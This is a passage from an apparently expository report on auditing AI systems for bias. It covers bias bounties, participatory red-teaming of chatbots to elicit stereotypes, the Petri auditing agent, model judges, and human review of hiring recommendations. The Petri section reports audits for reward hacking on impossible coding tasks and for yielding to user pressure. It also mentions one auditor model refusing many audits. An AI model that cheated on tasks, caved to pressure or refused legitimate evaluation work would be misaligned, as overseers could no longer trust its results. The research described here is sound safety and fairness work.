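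The site also offered examples of faults that experts had found. Students who looked at more examples reported more faults per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but those who looked at many often submitted slight variations on them. After seeing an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, one student reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" head shots. The number of reports is therefore higher than the number of different faults they found. Showing students which topics others had covered may reduce this repetition, since 12 of the 45 said that it led them to neglected topics, such as disability. All the students used the site, so it's unclear how much they would have found without it.

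Companies and universities have also held competitions to find harms. In 2021 Twitter released its cropping code and held a contest at the hacking conference DEF CON for outsiders to document the system's biases. Twitter called it the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. The company's researchers later acknowledged that a professional audit can't foresee every problem. At DEF CON in 2023, visitors to a red-teaming event searched generative AI models for vulnerabilities and harmful biases.

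Over 20 days in autumn 2023, Penn State University's Bias-a-Thon challenged students and staff to find prompts that produced biased answers. The 52 participants submitted 75 prompts, mostly tested on ChatGPT, and Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2024) analysed the entries in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* Participants found familiar biases about gender, race, age and disability, but also some that few auditors would have listed. The winning entry, according to Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, showed that models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable. Another participant objected that a model asked to fill a data-analysis job had chosen a language model over a data-science student.

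Each entry came with a screenshot of a single answer, which could have been a fluke. Guo and colleagues therefore ran 66 of the prompts on nine models, 20 times each, and reproduced 53 of them, or 80.3%. A prompt that asks a model to choose between two options counted as reproduced if at least one of the nine models chose the same option at least 15 times out of 20. If all nine had chosen by tossing a coin, about a third of these prompts would still have passed. For prompts that ask for free text, a single biased answer from any model was enough. Most of the findings could therefore occur again, but the 80.3% doesn't show that they would occur often.

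Penn State says the participants' plain questions were just as effective as experts' technical methods. The reproducibility test can't support this comparison, because it ran only the contest's prompts.

### A search by people whom the stereotype targets

Most participants in these studies chose which biases to look for. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, instead recruited people to look for prejudice against their own group. In South Korea, graduates of universities outside the Seoul area are stereotyped as less able, which affects hiring, friendships and marriage. Outsiders can easily overlook this stereotype because admission seems to reward merit, although family income and place of residence also affect who gets in.

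Twenty students and graduates of these universities each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful statements about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Outsiders might have judged some attempts differently.

Participants based the conversations on things they had experienced, heard about or feared. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area usually wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so he explored how such a parent might talk about a tutor like him. Others asked about job interviews, blind dates and family meals. When an answer gave participants the same unease they had felt in real encounters, they asked more about that subject.

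Participants also recognised harm in answers that contained no insult. The most common fault, marked 35 times, was assuming that regional universities were inferior. They marked 27 cases where the chatbot described real inequality without criticising it. Some answers advised graduates to overcome discrimination by their own efforts, and participants consistently considered this harmful because it treated the prejudice as something graduates had to live with. A search for offensive words would probably have missed much of this.

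The work was upsetting. Kim and colleagues gave participants questionnaires before and after the task:

| Measure | Change | Size of the change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

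Cohen's d here is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of reactions such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some came to believe that other people privately held the views the chatbot had expressed. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a less careful project might do more harm.

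Participants also described benefits. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting other people from the same treatment. Some welcomed the chance to talk openly about a prejudice they rarely discussed, and some were comforted when the chatbot refused to disparage them. But one person whose attempts all failed felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get the chatbot to call people like them inferior.

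The questionnaires measured only how people felt immediately afterwards, and no comparison group did a different task. The study also did not have an automated tool, or people from Seoul's universities, search the same chatbots for the same length of time. It therefore shows how lived experience guided the search, but does not by itself show that these participants found more than software or outsiders would have. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that one argument for automated red-teaming is that it spares people such distress, but warns that relying too much on automation can weaken red-teamers' control over their work, which their expertise depends on.

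### How auditing agents search

Petri, a widely used auditing tool, uses two language models to examine a third, called the target. The first model, the auditor, starts with a short "seed instruction" that describes what kind of behaviour to look for. It invents a situation and writes everything except the target's replies, including the user's messages and the results of any software the target tries to use. After each reply, the auditor can continue the conversation or return to an earlier point and try something else. When the conversation ends, the second model, the judge, scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

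The auditor can invent situations that no person listed, but the seed instructions still determine what it looks for. The second version of Petri came with 181 seed instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). If none of them mentions appearance, the auditor is unlikely to ask about acne.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether giving an auditor more information about the target improves its audits. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in coding work. They looked for three behaviours, none of them bias: obeying harmful instructions, endorsing a bad code change under pressure from a user, and "reward hacking", which here meant cheating on a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly. For each behaviour, each auditor-target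 pair ran about 20 audits with no extra material, 20 with a real software project to draw on, and 20 with records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark.

Only reward hacking showed a consistent effect, and the two kinds of material moved its score in opposite directions. The software project reduced the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two already scored near the minimum. Slater and colleagues had suggested beforehand that such material might tie the auditor to one setting and limit its creativity. The benchmark records raised the score in all four pairs, in one from 1.7 to 6.1.

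The records may have contributed little. They came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase in scores. A description of the behaviour apparently helped the auditors more than examples of the target's past conduct. The increase also disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently, and scores varied a lot between audits with identical settings.

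If these results carry over to bias, an employer who runs an auditing agent once and gets a low score has learned little, because a different description of the same behaviour might have produced a high score. Agents can also refuse to carry out audits. GPT-5.6 Sol refused so many audits about harmful instructions that Slater and colleagues had to exclude its results for that behaviour.

### Coverage and repetition

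An automated search can run thousands of tests that cover only a few kinds of situation. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects in a customer-service agent, then tested it with cases that a program generated by combining the agent's requirements with different kinds of customer and situation. Tests of routine requests alone detected none of the defects, while the same number of tests spread across several kinds of situation detected one, but only in 5 of 20 random samples of tests.

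Yadav shows why an overall score can hide a fault. If 4 of 200 tests involve a customer who uses a wheelchair, and a new fault makes the agent fail all four when it normally passes them, its overall pass rate falls by only 2 percentage points, which is easily mistaken for chance. Scoring each type of customer separately would reveal the problem, just as testing each job separately revealed gaps in the hiring records. If the tests included no such customers, separate scoring would help only if the fault also affected other people. One defect in Yadav's study, which made the agent pass customers on to someone else unnecessarily, showed up even though no test had targeted it.

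The automated search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* reported 13 biases in hiring decisions, but six were versions of a gender bias and six of a racial one. These versions differed in how the software signalled the group, for example by changing a pronoun or a first name. The thirteenth bias was a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. The researchers kept the near-duplicates because different signals might reveal different things, but the total of 13 exaggerates the search's breadth.

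As with the tests of many separate jobs, the significance threshold becomes stricter as the software tests more features, so a wider search needs more data to detect a bias of the same size. The software also proposes all its features at the start, from the applications alone. Afterwards it only drops or retests them, whereas Twitter's users could invent the tie test after seeing the first results.

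Other tools search a model's writing instead of its decisions. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) extracts the ideas a model connects with different groups when it writes freely, such as a link between Asian people and "struggles to communicate". Because the framework looks for associations with demographic groups, it probably would not have found the preference for clear skin.

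Products that adapt to each user are harder to search for harms. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how a particular person interacts with the system. An auditing agent that starts every conversation with no user history may never see what a chatbot tells someone after months of use.

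### Has anyone compared people with software?

Very few studies have people and software search the same system for bias with the same time or budget. *Biases in the Blind Spot* comes closest, because its software found the biases that researchers had previously found by hand, along with some new ones. But the earlier researchers had set out to measure particular biases, not to find as many as possible, so this was not a fair comparison. The paper also can't show what the software missed, since nobody searched the same models by hand for biases outside the usual categories.

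Kim and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that human red teams are better at finding stereotypes that depend on culture and context, but they did not test this themselves. Other researchers have studied people who used AI to help audit a shopping agent, and their study is more relevant to how people and software can work together.

Computer security offers a more direct comparison, though finding a security hole is a different task from recognising a stereotype. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people looked for weaknesses in a computer system, half of them with a language model's help. An AI agent working alone found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person without AI. The assisted group found 58 that the unassisted group missed, but the unassisted group found 16 that the assisted group missed, including 11 of the more serious ones.

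## Judging whether an output is biased in its social setting

Paired tests and open-ended searches can find differences in a system's outputs, such as a chatbot describing two groups in different words. Someone then has to decide whether the difference is bias and whether it hurts anyone. No formula can settle this, because treating groups differently is sometimes fairer than treating them identically.

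*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. The rule covers both baseball caps and hijabs, but American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice, so the shop can enforce the rule against the cap but may have to waive it for the hijab. If an auditor swapped one for the other in a question to a legal chatbot, a paired test would flag the difference between the two correct answers.

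Whether an output is biased also depends on history and place. Wang, Phan and colleagues score a joke about people needing a loan to buy food as more harmful when the people are African than when they are European, because the joke about Africans repeats an existing stereotype. An Indian surname can reveal a person's caste to a reader in Delhi and mean nothing to most readers in Ohio. People also often disagree about the same output.

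### Five hundred people rank an atlas of disparities

The largest test of what people make of such differences is *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, from November 2026. To look beyond hiring and lending, the researchers took 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days. They paired each activity with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 combinations. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario with two reasonable courses of action, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It then played 20 invented people from each group, with different names, backgrounds and personalities, and chose an action as each of them. The size of a disparity is the highest group's rate of choosing a given action minus the lowest group's. If 18 of the 20 invented people in the highest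 group called the nurse and 6 of the 20 in the lowest did, the disparity would be 0.6.

The pipeline dropped a scenario if a first run with a third of the personas showed a gap below 0.12. It ran the others in full and kept those with a p-value below 0.05. When a scenario failed, GPT-5.4 could write up to three replacements, given the size of the previous gap. Two researchers then tried to guess which characteristic each remaining scenario tested. They discussed 40 scenarios that seemed to reveal the characteristic and removed 26. For example, a choice between "exploring international foods" and browsing local products might produce a racial gap by hinting that some groups are foreign. After a check for coherence, 506 cases remained, covering all 17 of the survey's main categories.

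This number doesn't measure how often AI agents stereotype people. The pipeline kept rewriting scenarios until it found a gap between groups, and the researchers did not correct the p-values for repeated attempts, so some of the cases are probably flukes. Most probably aren't, because when the researchers reran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices fell in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them. But the rerun used the same personas, so any accidental difference between the groups' invented personalities would have carried over.

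Some differences between groups recurred across unrelated scenarios. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. Only a quarter of very conservative personas completed the census online, while all personas in the other political groups did. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy, and all 20 made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In 48.6% of cases, every persona in at least one group made the same choice.

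An assistant that assumed a Native American user preferred informal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online, and text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. Each choice looks harmless alone, but together they would leave the user with fewer records to support a later complaint or refund request.

The researchers showed the 306 cases to 500 American adults, two at a time, and asked which one should have priority in a review of AI bias. Of the adults, 199 made ten choices each and were asked to explain them, and 301 made 20 each without explanations, for a total of 8,010 choices. The researchers used some pairs repeatedly to measure agreement. On these, people chose the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, the split would be about 62 to 38, since two people picked at random would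 then agree with probability 0.62² + 0.38², or 0.529.

A preference that weak says little about any one person's choice, but it adds up over many choices. Each case appeared in about 52 comparisons. To combine them, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every case a priority score s. The probability that people choose case i over case j depends on the difference between the two scores:

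P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

By this method, 36 cases had reliably high priority and 34 had reliably low priority. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, an average of only 17 cases fell into either group. The crowd therefore distinguished some cases, but more than three quarters of all cases had no clear priority.

### What people noticed and what they excused

The highest-priority case concerned socialising before a job interview, and the lowest concerned reading to a child past bedtime. Participants most often said they had based their choice on the situation, but the category of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. Decisions with higher stakes ranked higher, as did cases in which a whole group chose the same action, which several participants found implausible.

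The size of the disparity predicted priority only for political ideology (a correlation of 0.26), not for race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06). The explanations people gave suggest why, since 21% of those in cases about race mentioned stereotyping or racism, compared with 5% for political ideology. Many people seem to have thought that race should make no difference to the choice, so they objected to a small gap as much as a large one. They were more willing to believe that conservatives and liberals behave differently, so a large gap could seem excessive when a small one did not.

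The 88 participants gave 451 explanations. They tended to treat an agent's choice as a claim about real members of the group and to ask whether it matched their expectations. They objected to a stereotype in 40 explanations, called a difference arbitrary in 27, and thought the result misrepresented how the group behaves in 51. In another 28, they dismissed a disparity because it seemed realistic.

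Participants gave opposing interpretations of thirty-one cases. In one, a stranger was at the door, and female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren. One participant objected that this made women seem scared of anyone who rang the bell, another thought it "definitely fits" how a woman would act, and a third thought it revealed something about society.

Some people judged disparities by whether they matched their own stereotypes. One accepted a disparity because men are "more handsoff" with children. Another rejected a case in which male personas called caregivers more often, because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure". Only 13 explanations openly used a stereotype to defend a disparity, and nine rejected a disparity for contradicting one. These counts could understate how often people relied on stereotypes, because they may be reluctant to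 admit it in writing.

Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall. The name-tag case ranked 276th of 306, although the split was extremely clear, and some participants found it believable that non-binary people would want to make their own. A low rank doesn't mean a portrayal is harmless, because participants had to choose one case from each pair and weren't a representative sample of the public, let alone of the groups portrayed. The researchers recommend recruiting people from those groups and keeping dissenting explanations alongside the ranking. They also suggest asking reviewers whether they would want an agent to make decisions for them based on their race.

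### Noticing skewed training data

People do worse when they have to notice a disparity themselves than when they are told it exists, as the atlas participants were. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three online experiments with 769 people. Participants looked at sample photographs from the training data of a prototype that recognised emotions in faces, and said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally.

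In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, one set of training data contained only White faces. The third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and White participants, compared five sets: happy White and sad Black faces, the reverse, only White faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

Most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They generally became suspicious only when they saw the system misread Black people's emotions while reading White people's correctly. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than White participants to perceive bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They often perceived none when the training photographs left out Black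 people, although this can also make a system work worse for Black people.

Belonging to the affected group therefore helped people notice an insulting portrayal of it more than it helped them notice an absence. Likewise, in the Korean red-teaming study, graduates of regional universities recognised slights in answers that contained no insult. Neither result suggests that an auditor can rely on people to find what is wrong with a training set by looking at it. Showing them how the system performs for each group is likely to work better.

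### What a majority vote hides

Taking the majority's label can discard the objections of the only raters from the affected group. Suppose two of ten raters recognise a phrase used to demean their ethnic group, and the other eight see nothing wrong. Hiring 1,000 raters in the same proportions would produce the same wrong label and make it look more certain.

Real ratings differ less between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) analysed 43,402 existing ratings by 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average offensiveness rating was 0.052 above the overall average, and White raters' was 0.018 below it. The gap between the two groups is a little over a quarter of a step on the five-point scale the raters used. Men's and women's average offensiveness ratings were almost identical.

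Similar average ratings can conceal disagreement. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found an online comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies, and both groups averaged 0.375. All four men chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. The most common rating among all eight was the middle of the scale, with three votes, and a dataset that records only this rating omits that of the woman who was most offended.

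A lone dissenter may also have misread the text, so her rating doesn't settle the question either. It is a reason to review the text again, which is possible only if the auditor has kept the individual ratings and knows who gave them. Each text in this dataset had about six ratings, so a single person's rating may be the only evidence of a minority group's view of that text.

### How a model judge works

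A model judge is a model prompted to rate outputs in place of a human. The prompt defines what to look for, presents the output and lists the permitted answers, such as "biased" and "not biased" or the points of a scale. The model returns one of these answers, often with a reason and a level of confidence. If researchers can also see the probability the model assigns to each answer, they get a distribution of ratings instead of a single one. OpenAI used a model judge in 2024 to compare ChatGPT's responses to users with different names, and found that the judge matched human raters better on gender stereotypes than on racial ones.

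To validate a judge, researchers have several people label a sample of outputs under the same instructions. They measure how well those people agree with each other, and then how well the model agrees with them. Raw agreement can mislead when most outputs are harmless. If two people each call 90% of outputs harmless at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which counts only agreement beyond chance:

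κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 91% of those outputs, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a benchmark of gender bias in the stories models write about people's relationships, follows these steps. Two women and two men labelled 100 stories on three questions, including who had the higher status and who was the main character. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was between 0.68 and 0.71. Two model judges matched the majority label for status in 82% and 86% of stories, but for the main character in only about 70%. Judges this accurate can help rank systems by their average over many stories, but an error rate of about 30% on the main character is too high for deciding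 whether a particular story is biased.

Agreement can be far lower on subtler questions. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), people and the open model OLMo 2 32B rated more than 1,000 replies to hateful posts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.14 on whether a reply was coherent and below 0.05 on whether it was relevant, aggressive or suitable. Agreement varied with the group the post attacked, but was not consistently higher or lower for any group.

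Some validation studies count only one kind of error. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) tested 12 models, all now old, on scenarios that human annotators had considered biased. DeepSeek-R1 called 3% of them unbiased, GPT-4o 12% and Llama 3.1 8B 33%. The models missed more when the biased assumption sounded harmless. For example, they flagged a guess about who was uncomfortable using a phone more often than a guess about who was helping the other person to learn. But since every scenario was biased, a model that always answered "biased" would have scored perfectly. That may be why one of the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, missed only 4%.

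Hints about other people's opinions can also sway a judge. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, added sentences such as "Leading experts in the field recommend Option B" to questions with known answers. No model they tested resisted every kind of hint. Having a second model review the first one's reasoning raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.4%, but this required a different reviewer for each kind of hint, and so knowing in advance which kind the question contained. The best single reviewer raised accuracy only to 82.4%. An auditor who tells a judge that a user complained about an answer may be giving it a similar hint, although the hints in this study had nothing to do with social groups.

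### The same insult about different groups

High overall accuracy can hide a judge's own bias. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models as hate-speech judges on 421 sentence templates, filling in each one for seven groups so that only the group changed. On the full test set that the templates came from, all four models scored above 95% in balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements.

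Two of them nevertheless missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Researchers reported a similar gap in older classifiers in 2021.

The models' written reasons help to explain the gap. A model would describe an attack on "trans people like you" as abuse of a protected group, but the same sentence about women as dislike of one individual. Hy4's reasons shifted in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women. Auditors learned little from such reasons in the hiring and triage tests described earlier, but here Wang and Song could compare the reasons for two sentences that differed only in the group named and received opposite verdicts.

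Wang and Song added a definition that named sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. The definition did not mention immigrants, and one model then missed more of the hateful statements about them than it had before.

A majority vote among several models gives less protection against errors when the models tend to make the same ones. All four models were wrong about the same statement 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors concerned abuse of individuals, which the models counted as hate speech and the test's definition did not. Whether the models were wrong about those statements depends on which definition one prefers.

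Moderation software can also flag harmless text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reviews studies in which older classifiers flagged neutral sentences for containing a word such as "woman" and associated features of African American English with hate speech. In Wang and Song's tests, differences between groups in false alarms mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical across groups. The differences came largely from slurs that members of some groups use among themselves, which the test set included only for those groups.

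### Whose judgement a model reproduces

Even without instructions about whose viewpoint to take, a model judge gives ratings that are closer to some groups' than to others'. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the ratings of 23 open models with those of each human group. For each text, they calculated how much of a model's probability they would have to move along the five-point scale, and how far, to reproduce the group's spread of ratings. On average, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college graduates better than people with less education. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, the extra mismatch with Black raters was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step.

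When instruction-trained models were told to rate as a Black person would, their ratings matched those of Black raters less closely, especially for offensiveness. The instruction raised the models' offensiveness ratings by 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Black raters' average was only 0.052 above the overall average. Telling a model to rate as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039, although women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average. These increases reflected an expectation that both groups take offence more easily. On the comment about politicians, one large model told to rate as a woman erred in the other direction, putting 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", an answer that only two of the four women had given.

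Larger models matched human raters better overall, but they were no better at adopting a group's viewpoint. The study covered three tasks, all in English, and did not test any of the leading commercial models. Still, the result is another reason to recruit raters from the affected group instead of asking a model to simulate them.

### Judging in other languages

A judge's accuracy can change with the language, as a system's bias did in the police-dispatch tests. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used three models to judge whether other models had complied with requests for misinformation. The judges agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, including Arabic, French and Turkish, but clearly less often in Igbo, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak. This task is also simpler than deciding whether a sentence demeans somebody.

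*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) shows how much two automated tools can disagree about bias. One tool flagged possible biases in machine translations, and a model judge then reviewed the flags. The judge confirmed 49% of the flags overall and 61% of those for gender bias, but only 14% of those for racial bias. These figures don't show which tool was right, because both could be wrong about the same translation. Finding out would take people who know both languages and their cultures.

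*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a checklist for validating LLM judges across languages. It covers whether people have evaluated at least part of the data in every language, how the researchers chose those people, and whether the researchers allowed for disagreement and bias among them. An employer whose applicants write in six languages would therefore have to validate its judge separately in each language.

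### Do models lack social context?

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares models' estimates of what people consider appropriate with individuals' own ratings. The study used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a setting, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of them for appropriateness from 0 to 9, and models estimated the average rating of each combination. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. When the models had to give whole numbers, as participants did, GPT-4.5 outperformed 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%. These results make it hard to maintain the strong form of a common argument for human review, that a model can't understand what is acceptable in a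 society because it has no experience of it.

The comparison favoured the models because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating but asked people for their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate kissing at the cinema at 3 and the other half at 7. The average is 5, so every participant is off by two points, while a model that answers 5 is exactly right. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of what society accepts. That is plausible, but they didn't test people on predicting the average.

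The models tended to err in the same direction. Participants rated the acceptability of reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, perhaps because people thought of hymns and scripture and the model's answer reflected silent reading during a service. Most of the models also underestimated it. Because the models share such gaps, comparing one model's answers with another's won't reliably reveal them.

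Accuracy about the average American doesn't extend to the rest of the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, by some of the same researchers (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), compared four models' estimates with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

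Prompting the models in the local language helped a little. But Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the estimates they had given for the United States. A model judge that has no information about where an output will appear may therefore apply something like American norms.

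### When a model reproduces a hierarchy

Models can also reflect a local norm too closely. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) audited how five models rate potential spouses in India, where families often consider caste, a hereditary ranking of social groups. The researchers took 200 anonymous profiles from a matrimonial website and varied each one across five castes and five income levels, which produced 5,000 versions. The models rated each version from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, taking the point of view of a man or woman of a stated caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

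Same-caste matches received average ratings up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew, and Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, received a further penalty. For instance, the GPT model, in the role of a Dalit man, rated women from the neighbouring Shudra caste at 5.65 and women from the highest caste, the Brahmins, at 4.63. BharatGPT, a model made for India, also rated Dalits lower. A small Qwen model made little distinction between castes.

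These ratings show that most of the models had learned a good deal of social context. The audit prompted the models to take the viewpoint of somebody from a traditional family, and a human matchmaker might well have given similar answers. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages were between people of different castes. The audit did not compare the models' ratings with those of Indian families, so it can't show whether the models exaggerated the hierarchy or described it accurately.

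Even accurate ratings could be harmful, depending on how they are used. A sociologist might find an accurate forecast of how families would react to a marriage useful. A matchmaking service that used the same forecast to rank candidates would hide Dalits from people who might have been happy to meet them. The health-care tool's accurate cost forecasts did similar harm once hospitals used them to choose patients. The studies of everyday norms measure only the ability to predict a norm, not the ability to decide whether to enforce it.

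### When groups should be treated differently

Other tests come closer to the second task by asking models to recognise when treating groups differently is justified. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. Half the questions in each set require the model to distinguish between two groups, as with the cap and the hijab, and the other half require it to treat them the same.

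GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B had almost perfect scores on established benchmarks but seldom scored above 75% on the new ones. More capable models were no better at recognising relevant differences. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated four of the tests on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule to apply, so they split the task in two. The model first decided whether group membership mattered in the situation and then answered the question. This improved the recognition of justified differences in nearly every case, but it had a cost. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action, where questions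 ask whether Black or White Americans should get extra help to enter an occupation, were as follows:

| Instruction | Correct when one group should get help | Correct when neither should |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 77% | 44% |
| Question, then a request for an unbiased answer without stereotypes | 5% | 100% |
| Two steps | 90% | 14% |

The last column follows from the overall accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report. Asking for an unbiased answer made the model refuse help to almost everyone, and the two-step method made it recommend help in almost every case. In the first step of that method, the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of the questions, but it was relevant in only half. Neither instruction got the model to distinguish the two kinds of situation. The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so they might do better if they could write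 out their reasoning.

The answer key also reflects a moral position. It counts extra help for Black Americans as correct in occupations where they are underrepresented, and somebody who opposes affirmative action would mark those answers wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they advise against averaging the eight sets because each is based on different values. Half of the sets are explicitly about the United States, and the legal questions are based on American law at the end of 2024. An auditor in another country would need new questions and people who know that country's laws and history to decide the correct answers.

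## Reviewing AI recommendations one case at a time

The tests described so far compare many outputs at once. After a system is deployed, the main safeguard is often a reviewer who sees one case at a time, such as a recruiter who approves or overrules the software's recommendation on each applicant.

Employers have several reasons to have a person review AI recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) mentions that people can adapt to different social contexts, that somebody remains accountable, and that applicants can challenge the reasoning. It cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. A reviewer can also reduce a company's legal duties, as under New York City's audit law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

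The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision, though case-by-case approval is an obvious way to comply. These duties were originally due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments move the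 date to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 also says overseers should stay aware of automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes this as following a tool's recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. Automation bias can lead people to act on a bad recommendation or miss a problem the tool did not flag, and it can affect recruiters as well as auditors who accept an auditing agent's verdicts. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is better than one's own judgement. A reviewer with neither tendency can still miss bias, because a disparity is a pattern across cases and the reviewer sees one case at a time.

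### What one case can show

Suppose a recruiter reviews these six recommendations for an office manager's job over two weeks:

| Applicant | Weak point | Recommendation | Software's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Two years out of work | Reject | Little recent experience |
| Aisha | Has never managed staff | Reject | Not ready to lead a team |
| James | Three jobs in four years | Interview | Varied background |
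| David | Two years out of work | Interview | Solid experience overall |
| Elena | Three jobs in four years | Reject | May not stay long |
| Tom | Has never managed staff | Interview | Could grow into the role |

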